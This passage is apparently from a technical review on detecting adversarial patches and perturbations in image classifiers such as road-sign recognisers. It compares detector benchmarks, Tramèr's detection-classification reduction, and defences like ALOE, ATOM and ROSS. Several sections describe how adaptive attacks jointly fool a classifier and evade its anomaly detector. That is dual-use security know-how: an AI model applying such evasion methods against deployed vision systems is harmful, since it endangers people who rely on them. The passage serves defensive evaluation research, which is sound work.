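Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, built a dataset of the same size, again by digitally adding ten patches from ImageNet-Patch. They extracted features with VGG16 or a ViT and trained a conventional classifier on them, rather than fine-tuning a network. They trained each detector on 1,200 clean images and 1,200 images with one patch. The test set held 800 other clean images and 800 images for each patch.

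When detectors were tested on the same patch used in training, the best pairing was VGG16 features with AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers. It reached an average accuracy of 99.3% on COCO and 99.0% on ImageNet. Random forests, which combine larger decision trees, came within 0.3 percentage points.

They then tested each detector on the nine patches it had not seen. AdaBoost and random forests lost the most accuracy. The best pairing was now ViT features with a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each example. The table shows the accuracy of the SGD classifier with both backbones:

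| Features | COCO, seen | COCO, unseen | ImageNet, seen | ImageNet, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 71.2% | 97.9% | 69.3% |
| ViT | 96.8% | 79.9% | 96.5% | 76.9% |

Performance on unseen patches also depended on which patch the detector was trained on. On ImageNet, the ViT detectors' averages ranged from 73% to 84%. With VGG16 and SGD, the detector trained on one patch scored 99% on that patch, among the highest such results, but averaged only 57% on the others. An easily detected patch can be a poor training example, perhaps because a single distinctive cue is enough to separate it from clean images.

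Kumar and Agarwal also compared ViT and SGD with networks they fine-tuned on the same task. A fine-tuned MobileNetV2 had a higher average on unseen ImageNet patches, but its results varied more from patch to patch.

Cameras add noise, so the tests were repeated with three kinds of digital noise that were absent from training. On seen patches, VGG16 with SGD dropped 2 to 3 points. On unseen patches, ViT with SGD dropped about 5 to 6 points, to roughly 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet. The noise also made the patches more effective. With a ResNet-18 classifier, the share of patched images assigned to the attacker's class rose from 46% to about 78%.

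The detection tests count every patched image as an attack, whether or not the patch fools a classifier. The patches were optimised against three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Only 0.7% of patched images made a ViT output the attacker's class, so nearly all the attacks in the test would have missed their intended label if that ViT were the main classifier.

### Why the rankings reverse

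Kumar and Agarwal found that the best backbone and the best classifier both change when the patches are new. They did not run experiments to isolate the cause, so the explanations here are conjecture.

The classifiers may differ because they use different numbers of features. By default, AdaBoost in scikit-learn, the software library Kumar and Agarwal used, combines at most 50 decision trees, each of which compares a single feature with a threshold. Training stops early if the trees already fit the training data perfectly. The library's *SGDClassifier* instead computes a weighted sum of all the features and penalises large weights, which encourages it to spread the decision over many features.

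Suppose clean images have features near $(0, 0, 0)$ and the training patch changes them to $(4, 2, 2)$. A single split at 2 on the first feature separates the two groups, so AdaBoost can stop there. A linear detector might use weights of 4, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 12, which gives the training patch a score of 24. A new patch with features $(1, 3, 3)$ falls on the clean side of the split, but the linear detector gives it a score of 16 and flags it.

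This cannot be the full explanation. Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum of all the features, but with ViT features it averaged only about 73% on unseen COCO patches, more than 6 points below SGD.

The VGG16 backbone builds its features from small neighbouring areas and may capture the exact texture of a patch, which would make known patches easy to recognise but would not help much with new ones. A ViT can relate distant parts of the image from its first layers, so its features may indicate that something does not fit the scene. But the detailed comparison covers only one network of each type, and the two may differ in other ways, such as size and training data.

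Research on AI-generated images suggests that training data could matter more than architecture. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examined a ResNet-50 trained on fakes from one image generator. The network had learned to recognize that generator's marks and treated everything else as real, so in one test it correctly labelled 99.6% of real photographs but only 3% of fakes from a newer type of generator.

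A linear classifier on the fixed features of CLIP's ViT reached about 82% accuracy on unseen types of generator, compared with 53% to 58% for the fine-tuned ResNets. CLIP was trained on 400 million images with captions. Fine-tuning the same ViT on the fakes made it generalize poorly to unseen generators, and the fixed features of a ViT trained on ImageNet did not separate real from fake images well. In that task, a transformer worked well only when its features came from broad training data and stayed fixed.

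### What 77% accuracy means

Accuracy combines the share of clean images accepted with the share of patches caught. With ViT features, the SGD detectors averaged 96.5% accuracy on seen ImageNet patches, so they must have accepted at least 93% of clean images. If the tests on unseen patches used the same clean images and as many patched images as clean ones, 76.9% accuracy means the detectors caught only 54% to 61% of those patches.

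Accuracy also depends on the chosen threshold, while AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. In the example with 768 features, a detector had an AUROC of 86% and an accuracy of 72% on the same patch. The accuracy of 76.9% is therefore not directly comparable with the AUROC of 90% that Lorenz and colleagues measured for the plain Mahalanobis distance, and they also used a different attack. Neither Ojaswee and Agarwal nor Kumar and Agarwal tested a general anomaly score on their patches, so their results do not show whether training on patches works better than using such a score.

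Equal numbers of clean and patched images are also unrealistic. If one sign in 10,000 has a patch and the detector wrongly flags 3% of clean signs, it raises about 300 false alarms for every patched sign it encounters.

Printed patches may be even harder to detect, because a detector trained on digitally added patches may rely on their sharp edges and mismatched lighting. All ten patches also came from the same collection, so the unseen ones may resemble the training patch more than a new attacker's design would.

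### Would more varied patches help?

The main criticism of trained detectors is that they memorise the patches they have seen. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) demonstrates this using coloured digits. A detector trained on a broad collection of other images had an AUROC of 98%, but one trained on only some of the abnormal digits had an AUROC of 75%.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the training data had too little variety. In both experiments with ten patches, each detector was trained on only one. Training on nine patches and testing on the tenth would be closer to what a real operator would do.

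Kumar and Agarwal did try data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random. They used their best training patch with ViT features and SGD:

| Augmentation | Unseen patches | Unseen patches with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% |
| RandAugment (random image transformations) | 86% | 78% |
| Cutout (blanking out random squares) | 83% | 81% |
| Strong changes of colour and geometry | 86% | 81% |

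None of these made much difference. Adding random noise during training did not help either, and accuracy still fell from 85.3% to 79.8% when the test images had unseen noise. Augmentation changes how the photograph and its patch look, but it does not add new patch designs. More varied designs might therefore help, but these results do not test that.

The best evidence for training on varied patches comes from defences for object detectors. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, so that the system can cover them. They used both ready-made patches and patches newly optimised to evade the network, which continually added new designs to the training. They trained it on square patches, but the defence, called SAC, also worked against circles, triangles and other shapes.

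They also tested SAC on photographs of printed patches from the APRICOT collection. The network trained on photographs of 54 patches, and the test used 138 photographs of six others. SAC reduced the number of photographs in which the attack succeeded from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). This is useful evidence because the patches were physical and new to the network, but the numbers are small.

SAC did badly against some other patches when Zheng and colleagues retested it. They then retrained SAC and two other defences on a much more varied dataset, for which they had generated 94 types of patch using 13 attack methods. They left out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, to test the defences on unfamiliar patches. The figures are average precision at finding people, so they measure how well the object detector works after the defence:

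| Defence | AdvCloak, before and after retraining | AdvTshirt, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2%, 71.3% | 34.3%, 64.5% |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.3%, 22.4% | 8.2%, 37.5% |
| NAPGuard | 52.2%, 73.2% | 50.2%, 70.9% |

Every defence improved results against both attacks, although Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points against AdvCloak. The comparison used digital patches and tested person detection, so a road-sign classifier might benefit less.

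*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that training on anomalies that closely resemble normal data can make a detector worse at catching unseen anomalies of a different kind. Naturalistic patches might have this effect, so a developer who adds them to the training set should check that the detector still catches conspicuous patches.

A detector can also store known patches instead of training on them. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) describes a system that compares features from an image with a database of stored patches and uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to help decide whether a patch is present. Operators can add a new design to the database without retraining. The system finds a match only if the database contains a patch whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

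## Attackers who target the detector

Most researchers who test patch detectors use patches designed to fool only the classifier, but a real attacker can also adapt to the detector. Someone who knows that a road-sign system stores known patches will print one that isn't stored, and someone who knows how the detector scores images can look for a patch that keeps the score normal.

Sceptics conclude that testing a detector against attackers who do not know about it provides little evidence about its security, because those attackers have no reason to remove the traces it detects.

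### When the attack includes the detector's score

*TriScore* (2026) presents a post-hoc detector that combines the energy score with two other checks, and tests it against an attacker who knows about it. The digital attack aims for both a wrong class and a normal detector score, with an adjustable weight on the second goal. The table gives the share of images that were both misclassified and undetected, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images. The last column uses the best weight for each backbone.

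| Backbone | Attack ignores the detector | Attack targets both |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin transformer | 16.3% | 99.3% |

Judged by the unaware attack, the Swin transformer is the safest of the four. Against the aware attack, it is the least safe.

The attack's success also depends on the weight given to evasion. With the largest weight, the success rate fell to between 15% and 24%, probably because favoring evasion weakened the attack's effect on the classifier too much. A researcher who had tried only that weight could have reported that the detector resists adaptive attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends that researchers attack each detector directly and report how often the attack succeeds, so that nobody mistakes a weak attack's failure for evidence of a strong detector.

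Keeping the detector secret may not help much. Images made to evade TriScore also evaded five standard scores, including the energy score and the maximum softmax probability, at least 99% of the time. The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* that evaded a Mahalanobis detector also evaded a second one fitted to different data. One version with a separate covariance for each class seemed to resist the attack only because its threshold was set so badly that it flagged 77% of clean images.

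All of these attacks changed pixels directly. Fooling both the classifier and the detector is probably harder with a printed patch. Even in a digital test, the patch that Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed to evade ODDR barely fooled the classifier.

### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to distrust strong detection results. The argument concerns classifiers that can also reject an image. Such a classifier is robust on an image up to a distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. The distance can be any metric, such as the largest change to any pixel.

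Suppose someone has built a system that is robust up to 8/255. Tramèr proves that it can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to 4/255, on at least as many images. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works like this:

1. Run the system on $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts the image, output its label.
2. If the system rejects it, search the images within 4/255 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and output that label.

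To see why this works, let $x$ be the clean image, which the attacker has moved by at most 4/255. The search must find something, because $x$ itself is within reach and the system accepts it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The system never accepts and mislabels an image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the output is correct. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

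The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust up to 4/255 yields a detector that is robust up to 8/255. The detector rejects any image that has a differently classified neighbour within 4/255. It also rejects clean images that have such a neighbour, so its accuracy on clean images equals the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The new classifier has to search for an accepted image nearby. For a neural network, this is an intractable optimisation problem, so the classifier is possible in theory but too slow to use. Detection could therefore still be easier than classification when computing time is limited. Tramèr answers that robust classifiers seem to be held back by a lack of training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. This is a judgement about current methods, and Tramèr says the question is open.

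The theorem is most useful as a plausibility check. Tramèr compared the claimed robustness of 14 published detectors at distance $\epsilon$ with that of the best robust classifiers at $\epsilon/2$. For 12 of the detectors, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One of these was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose reported results on CIFAR-10 amount to at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. Lee and colleagues had tested only particular attacks, and Tramèr's comparison treats those as the worst case. This is a harsh way to read their results, but a buyer of a security product would need to read them that way.

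Results with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector from a different group had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

The reduction does not prove that detection is impossible or that any particular detector fails. It also does not cover patches, as Tramèr points out. The size of a patch is usually the number of pixels in one connected region, which is not a metric. Suppose an attacker places a small patch in one corner of an image and then another in the opposite corner. Each step is small, but a single patch that covers both corners may have to be as large as the image, which breaks the inequality that the proof relies on. Counting changed pixels wherever they lie does give a metric, so the reduction would apply to a detector said to withstand any change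 to, say, 1,000 pixels, but the claims made for patch detectors are usually weaker.

### Fooling the classifier and fooling the detector

Papers on OOD detectors often use "adversarial robustness" to describe tests of different things. Karunanayake and colleagues separate inputs meant to deceive the classifier from inputs meant to evade the detector. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) further divides attacks on the detector into those that make it accept an abnormal input and those that make it reject a normal one.

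The road-sign examples for these two attacks come from *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). The other two rows of the table apply the same scheme to attacks on the classifier.

| Aim | Starting image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier | Stop sign | The classifier outputs "speed limit", and the detector may or may not flag the image |
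| Get an abnormal input accepted | Mailbox | The detector accepts it, and the classifier calls it a stop sign |
| Get a normal input rejected | Stop sign | The detector rejects a genuine sign, and the car does not act on it |
| Fool both | Stop sign | The classifier outputs "speed limit", and the detector raises no alarm |

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) criticises earlier work for drawing conclusions about the detector from attacks on the classifier. Its own tests perturb both normal and abnormal images, which is harder for the detector than perturbing either kind alone because the two groups of scores move towards each other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe perturbing both as effectively doubling the pixel limit.

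A patch on a stop sign belongs in the first row if the attacker is unaware of the detector and in the last row otherwise. The defences described below come from research on the two middle rows. That research measures how stable a detector's score is, which also matters for the last row, but not how many misclassified signs the detector misses.

Making the detector reject a genuine sign probably takes less skill in the physical world than in the digital tests. An attacker who only wants the car to ignore a stop sign can cover it with a bin bag.

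### Is a patched sign still in-distribution?

Chen and colleagues define robust detection using a set $\Omega(x)$ of changes to an image $x$ that preserve its meaning. If $x$ shows a stop sign, so does $x + \delta$ for every $\delta$ in the set. They add that $x$ and $x + \delta$ then have the same membership, meaning that both are in-distribution or both are OOD. With $G = 1$ when the detector accepts an image and $G = 0$ when it rejects one, the error to minimise is

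$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P} \max_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} \mathbb{1}[G(x+\delta) = 0] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q} \max_{\delta \in \Omega(x)} \mathbb{1}[G(x+\delta) = 1]\right)$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of normal images and $Q$ is the distribution of abnormal images. The first term is the share of normal images that some allowed change can make the detector reject, and the second is the share of abnormal images that some allowed change can make it accept.

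Under this definition, a detector is wrong to flag a slightly altered stop sign, even if the alteration fools the classifier. Chen and colleagues accept this consequence and support it with an experiment. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with PGD at a limit of 1/255 and set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean images. The maximum softmax probability detector flagged 10.8% of the attacked images, and their own robust detector flagged 8.9%. They take these low rates as a sign that the attacked images are closer to in-distribution than to OOD. The same rates would be a failure for a detector meant to catch attacks.

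The definition suits invisible noise. Changing each pixel by one brightness step alters neither the object nor the look of the photograph, so it makes sense to assume that an image that keeps its meaning also stays in the distribution. A large patch leaves the object the same but adds unfamiliar content to the photograph, so the image can keep its meaning and still fall outside the distribution. Similarly, a pencil drawing of a stop sign keeps the sign's meaning, but few people would say that it comes from the same distribution as photographs taken from a car. If a patch covers most of the sign, the meaning is also in doubt.

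Lorenz and colleagues add to the definition a requirement that the classifier's attention map, a heatmap of the image regions that most influence its answer, differ between the attacked image and the clean one. This reflects a real effect of patches, which shift the map toward themselves. But the requirement is loose, because almost any change to an image alters the map a little, and the maps hardly changed for many images attacked with DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues also keep the rule that membership does not change, which is hardest to defend for their masked attack on one square.

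Under Tramèr's criterion, a system may either reject an altered image or classify it correctly, and it fails only if it assigns a wrong label without raising an alarm. This seems the better standard for a car's image classifier, since it doesn't require deciding whether an object with a sticker on it is out of distribution.

### Adversarial training with outliers

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier robust. At each training step, PGD looks for the small change to each image that most increases the error, and the network learns from the altered image. Chen and colleagues extended this to detection with a method called ALOE, which also uses a large collection of unrelated pictures as outliers. The network learns to give the right class for altered normal images and equal probabilities for altered outliers:

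$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\delta} \left[-\log F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \text{outliers}} \max_{\delta} \left[L_{CE}(F_\theta(x'+\delta), U)\right]$$

$F_\theta$ stands for the class probabilities, $U$ for equal probabilities over all classes, and $L_{CE}$ for the cross-entropy between them, which is smallest when the two match. After training, the maximum softmax probability can be the detector's score. The table compares this score on an ordinary network and an ALOE network. The attack perturbs both normal and abnormal images by at most 1/255.

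| Training images | AUROC, ordinary: clean, attacked | AUROC, ALOE: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 98.5%, 73.3% | 99.8%, 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6%, 10.3% | 98.3%, 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9%, 2.4% | 83.7%, 61.2% |

A change of a single brightness step is enough to make the ordinary detector fail on CIFAR-10. ALOE nearly removes the problem for road signs, but the abnormal inputs in that test were scenes, textures and everyday objects that look nothing like signs. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training on normal images alone gave an AUROC of 66.7% under attack. Adding unaltered outliers to the training raised it to 78.4%, and using altered outliers instead raised it to 91.3%.

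*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) improves the choice of outliers used in training. Most random pictures are so unlike the training data that a detector learns nothing from them. ATOM gives the classifier an extra class for outliers and uses the probability of that class as the anomaly score. Before each pass through the training data, it draws 400,000 random outliers and ranks them from least to most abnormal. For CIFAR-10, it skips the first 50,000, which are the hardest to tell from normal images, and trains on the next 100,000. It alters half of the outliers in each batch with PGD and leaves the normal images unaltered.

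On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted 20.6% of attacked outliers at the usual 95% threshold, while the best earlier method accepted 74.5%. In another test, slightly closer to physical conditions, the attacker makes 75 corrupted versions of each outlier, using 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and submits the one the detector scores as most normal. ATOM, which was not trained on these corruptions, accepted 25.3% of the submitted images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, it accepted 93.2%, so the CIFAR-10 result may not carry over to tasks with more classes.

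Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a method like ATOM, which alters only outliers in training, remains vulnerable to attacks that make the detector reject normal images. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) supports this with a stronger test, which attacked both normal and abnormal images with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the abnormal data, ATOM's AUROC fell from 94.2% to 1.6%, and ALOE's from 78.8% to 16.1%. This test was harder than ALOE's original evaluation, which used an eighth of that perturbation limit and abnormal images that were easier to distinguish from normal ones.

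Mirzaei and Mathis's own method, AROS, kept an AUROC of 80.1% under the same attack and 76.4% under a stronger attack that adapts to the model. AROS treats the features as a system that changes over time and trains it to return to a stable point after a small disturbance. Its scores are much higher than those of ALOE and ATOM, but they were reported by its designers, and ALOE's results also looked strong before someone else tested it.

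### Smoothing the score with ROSS

Smoothing, unlike adversarial training, does not require retraining the classifier. The detector adds random noise to several copies of the image, scores each copy and combines the scores. This should weaken attacks that rely on a precise pattern of pixel changes.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, call their version ROSS. It works with any base score that is higher for normal images:

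1. Make 25 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, $S_{\text{med}}$.
4. Take the median distance of the scores from that median, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which measures how unstable the score is.
5. Add a bonus for stability if the median is high enough.

"High enough" means above $S_{95}$, the value that 95% of held-out clean images exceed. The final score is

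$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. The idea is that scores change little around a familiar image and fluctuate around an unfamiliar one. For example, with $S_{95} = 0.6$:

| Image | Median | Instability | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and stable | 0.9 | 0.01 | 2.40 |
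| High but unstable | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Low and stable | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Stoica and colleagues withhold the bonus from low medians because some very unfamiliar images get scores that are low but steady.

The bonus never changes whether an image scores above $S_{95}$. A detector with $S_{95}$ as its threshold would therefore make the same decisions using the plain median, and the bonus matters only for stricter thresholds and for AUROC. The published attack tests do not include the plain median, so it is unclear how much of the robustness comes from the bonus and how much from the noise.

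The next table shows the maximum softmax probability, with and without ROSS, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attack raises the scores of abnormal images so that the detector accepts them.

| Pixel limit | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, with ROSS | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, with ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 57.81% | 77.65% | 92.59% | 55.87% |
| 4/255 | 25.06% | 69.98% | 99.27% | 69.03% |
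| 8/255 | 3.76% | 52.65% | 99.99% | 89.83% |

At 8/255, the gain is almost 49 points, but the result is still close to chance and the detector accepts nine out of ten attacked images. The best of the four base scores tested reached 58.81%. On CIFAR-100, ROSS raised the softmax figure from 5.73% to 37.54%, so in most comparisons the detector still rated the attacked image as more normal than the clean one.

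The protection makes detection worse on clean images. With a different base score and noise of 0.025, AUROC was 91.15% without an attack and 18.94% at 8/255. With noise of 0.1, the figures were 84.72% and 54.32%. The share of unfamiliar images accepted rose from 32% to 46%, although Stoica and colleagues call the loss minimal. With noise of 0.25, the attack only lowered AUROC from 58.84% to 50.46%, because the detector barely worked even without an attack.

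These attacks follow the gradient of the base score and don't account for ROSS. In the supplement's adaptive test, the attacker averages over the random noise and targets the ROSS score. This attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. Stoica and colleagues say this is because the base score gives a more precise direction at this noise level. That may be right, but the test used five noisy copies instead of 25, one dataset and a limit of 4/255. An attacker with full knowledge can always use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse has not found the worst case. Other attacks, which could not use the network's gradients, also failed to reduce the score reliably within 8/255.

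The paper's introduction promises results on robustly trained networks, but neither the evaluation nor the supplement contains any. Mirzaei and Mathis give a rough indication of how much such training helps an unsmoothed score. Under their attack, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 25.6% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 4.3% on an ordinary one. Smoothing might raise the AUROC further, but the combination remains untested.

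### Pixel limits do not describe patches

The tests of ALOE, AROS and ROSS all limit how far each pixel can change, but patches are not bound by such a limit. Withstanding changes of up to 8/255 per pixel across the whole image is therefore not direct evidence that a detector can withstand a sticker.

ROSS could even favour an effective adversarial patch. If a patch is robust enough to work when printed, the classifier is likely to keep predicting the wrong class under mild random noise. The 25 scores would then be high and close together, so the patched image would receive the bonus. Nobody has reported testing this, though it would be easy to do.

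### The roadmap of Lorenz and colleagues

Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels for evaluating a detector, so that papers can at least say how far they got:

| Level | What to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use strong attacks with settings that do not weaken them. FGSM is too weak, since it takes only one step |
| 2 | Go beyond a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, preferably to ImageNet |
| 3 | Consider how an attacker would get around the defence, for instance by approximating gradients that the detector hides |
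| 4 | Run adaptive attacks until the method fails, or alter abnormal inputs so that the detector accepts them |

The ROSS paper meets level 1 of this scheme. Its attack tests do not meet level 2, because they use a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets, and its ImageNet results are for clean images only. Its small adaptive test is a first step toward level 4.

Lorenz and colleagues want every new detector tested at level 1 and regard the other levels as optional. Sceptics would object that the same kind of test made the Swin transformer look safe in *TriScore*. The two sides disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Level 1 is useful to an operator worried about stickers copied from the internet, but one who expects a determined attacker needs level 4. No level requires testing with a printed patch, so neither operator learns how the detector handles one.

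## Whether attacked images look unusual to a classifier

An attacker who knows nothing about a detector cannot deliberately evade it, but the attack may still go undetected. A general anomaly score catches such an attack only if fooling the classifier also changes what the score measures. The best test is to run many detectors on the same attacked images. These comparisons show that scores differ greatly in how well they detect attacks, and that a score that is almost perfect on one attack can be no better than guessing on another.

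### Sixteen detectors on the same attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested sixteen post-hoc detectors from OpenOOD, a public benchmark that covers natural changes in the data but not attacks. They attacked each classifier with full access to its weights, but did not design the attacks to evade the detectors. They then measured how well each detector's scores separated the attacked images from clean ones.

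They used four digital attacks: PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and the masked version of PGD, which changes a single square and is the only clearly visible one. These are AUROC figures for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.93% | 49.18% | 89.98% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 73.33% | 65.11% | 50.99% |
| KNN | 55.74% | 68.43% | 58.09% | 48.40% |
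| ViM | 5.16% | 71.31% | 59.88% | 24.51% |
| ReAct | 4.15% | 74.14% | 62.88% | 20.13% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.08% | 70.45% | 60.76% | 22.21% |
| Energy score | 0.12% | 74.42% | 63.79% | 10.64% |

Thirteen of the sixteen detectors scored below 50% on PGD, and nine scored below 1%. The Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on PGD but no better than guessing on FGSM and DeepFool. No detector worked well on those two attacks, where the best scores were 74% and 65%.

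The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 90% on the visible square is the most encouraging result for physical attacks, but the detector is less useful in practice than that figure suggests. At the threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, it still accepted 52% of the attacked ones. KNN accepted 87%, and ReAct accepted nearly all of them.

The result also depends on the network and the data. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 69.9% on the masked attack, ranking eleventh of the sixteen detectors, behind the maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-100 it fell to 50.6%, while the relative Mahalanobis distance was best with 74.7%. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that current post-hoc detectors are not ready for real-world use while they remain vulnerable to such attacks.

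### How an attack makes an image look extra normal

The AUROC figures are near zero because PGD usually maximises the classifier's training loss, which is $-z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ for an image of class $y$. Once the attack has succeeded, some wrong class $j$ has a probability near 1, and the loss is approximately $z_j - z_y$. This difference has no natural maximum, so PGD keeps raising $z_j$ and lowering $z_y$ until it runs out of steps or reaches the pixel limit.

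A stop sign might pass through these stages:

| Stage | Logits (stop, speed limit, yield) | Top probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10, 3, 2 | 99.9% | 10.00 |
| Just misclassified | 6.4, 6.6, 2.5 | 54% | 7.21 |
| After many more steps | −4, 25, 3 | 100% | 25.00 |

If clean signs usually have energy scores around 10, a detector could flag the attacked sign when the classifier first misclassifies it. By the end of the attack, though, the sign would score as more normal than clean signs.

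This fits the results. DeepFool is designed to make the smallest change, so it tends to leave images near the second stage, and FGSM takes only one step. The logit scores detect both attacks to some extent, but their AUROC on DeepFool is still low, probably because the classifier is also unsure about many clean ImageNet photographs.

A detector that scores each image only by its largest logit provides more direct evidence. Its AUROC under PGD was 0.12%, so the attacked image had the larger top logit in 99.9% of pairs. Under the masked attack, its AUROC was 10.65%, so the image with the visible square had the larger top logit in about 89% of pairs.

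Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) note in *Expecting The Unexpected* that new classes generally produce shorter feature vectors, whereas attacks may produce abnormally long ones. A detector that treats short vectors as the sign of an unfamiliar object can therefore mistake an attacked image for a familiar one.

### Why a distance can still detect the attack

The Mahalanobis distance is large for features that go too far in any direction, including towards the attacker's class. In the two-feature example, speed-limit signs have mean $(8, 0)$, with variance 4 along $u$ and 0.25 along $v$. With the logit for "stop" fixed at zero, the logit for "speed limit" is $2u - 8$. An attack that keeps raising this logit can push the features well past the mean. The logit then grows linearly with the overshoot, but the squared distance grows with the square of the overshoot.

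The table shows a large overshoot, followed by a smaller one that also disturbs $v$:

| Image | Features | Energy score | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speed-limit sign | (8, 0) | 8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Attacked stop sign, large overshoot | (16, 0) | 24 | 16 | 8.8 |
| Attacked stop sign, smaller overshoot | (11, 2) | 14 | 18.25 | −0.2 |

Both attacked signs have more normal energy scores than the clean one. The Mahalanobis distance flags both at the earlier threshold of about 6. The relative distance flags the sign with the large overshoot but barely responds to the other, because it subtracts what is unusual about $v$.

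These rows resemble the results for PGD and the masked attack, where the relative distance reached 95% and 51%. One possible explanation is that PGD overshoots the wrong class, while the square mostly moves images in directions that all classes share. Confirming this would require measuring how far the attacked images moved in each direction of the feature space.

KNN cannot reliably detect this kind of overshoot. It scales every feature vector to length one, so a vector that doubles in length but keeps its direction gets the same score. It also gives no extra weight to directions in which clean images hardly vary. Both properties may help explain why KNN performs 44 points worse than the Mahalanobis distance under PGD.

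ViM uses the length of the feature vector, but its residual and the logits both grow only in proportion to that length. Suppose an image has a scaled residual of 9 and a top logit of 10. If an attack doubles the feature vector, measured from ViM's origin, these become 18 and 20. The gap between them grows from 1 to 2, so the image looks more normal to ViM.

For a small attack, the Mahalanobis distance loses its advantage. DeepFool only needs to move the stop sign's features from $(0, 0)$ to just past $(4, 0)$, which is on the boundary between the two classes. The squared distance there is about 4, below the threshold. In a network with 2,048 features, normal variation can easily hide an increase of this size.

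The Mahalanobis distance does not always beat KNN by much on PGD, either. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested both scores with the same fixed ViT on three digital attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 69.3% for the Mahalanobis distance and 69.2% for KNN. On STL-10, another collection of small photographs, it was 73.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 73.8% for KNN. These attacks took account of the detector, so the figures do not measure how well either score detects attacks that ignore it.

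An image whose logits look more normal than usual can still have unusual pixels. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used a separate network to estimate how probable each image's pixels were, and found that CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD had significantly lower likelihoods than natural images. This evidence of the attack did not depend on the classifier's confidence, but an attacker who also optimised for likelihood could give the altered images higher likelihoods than the originals.

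### What the averages in BROAD hide

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD to test whether detectors designed for new objects also detect other changes. It uses ImageNet as the normal data and has twelve sets of abnormal images. These cover new classes, attacked images, computer-generated pictures, corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs of objects from several known classes together.

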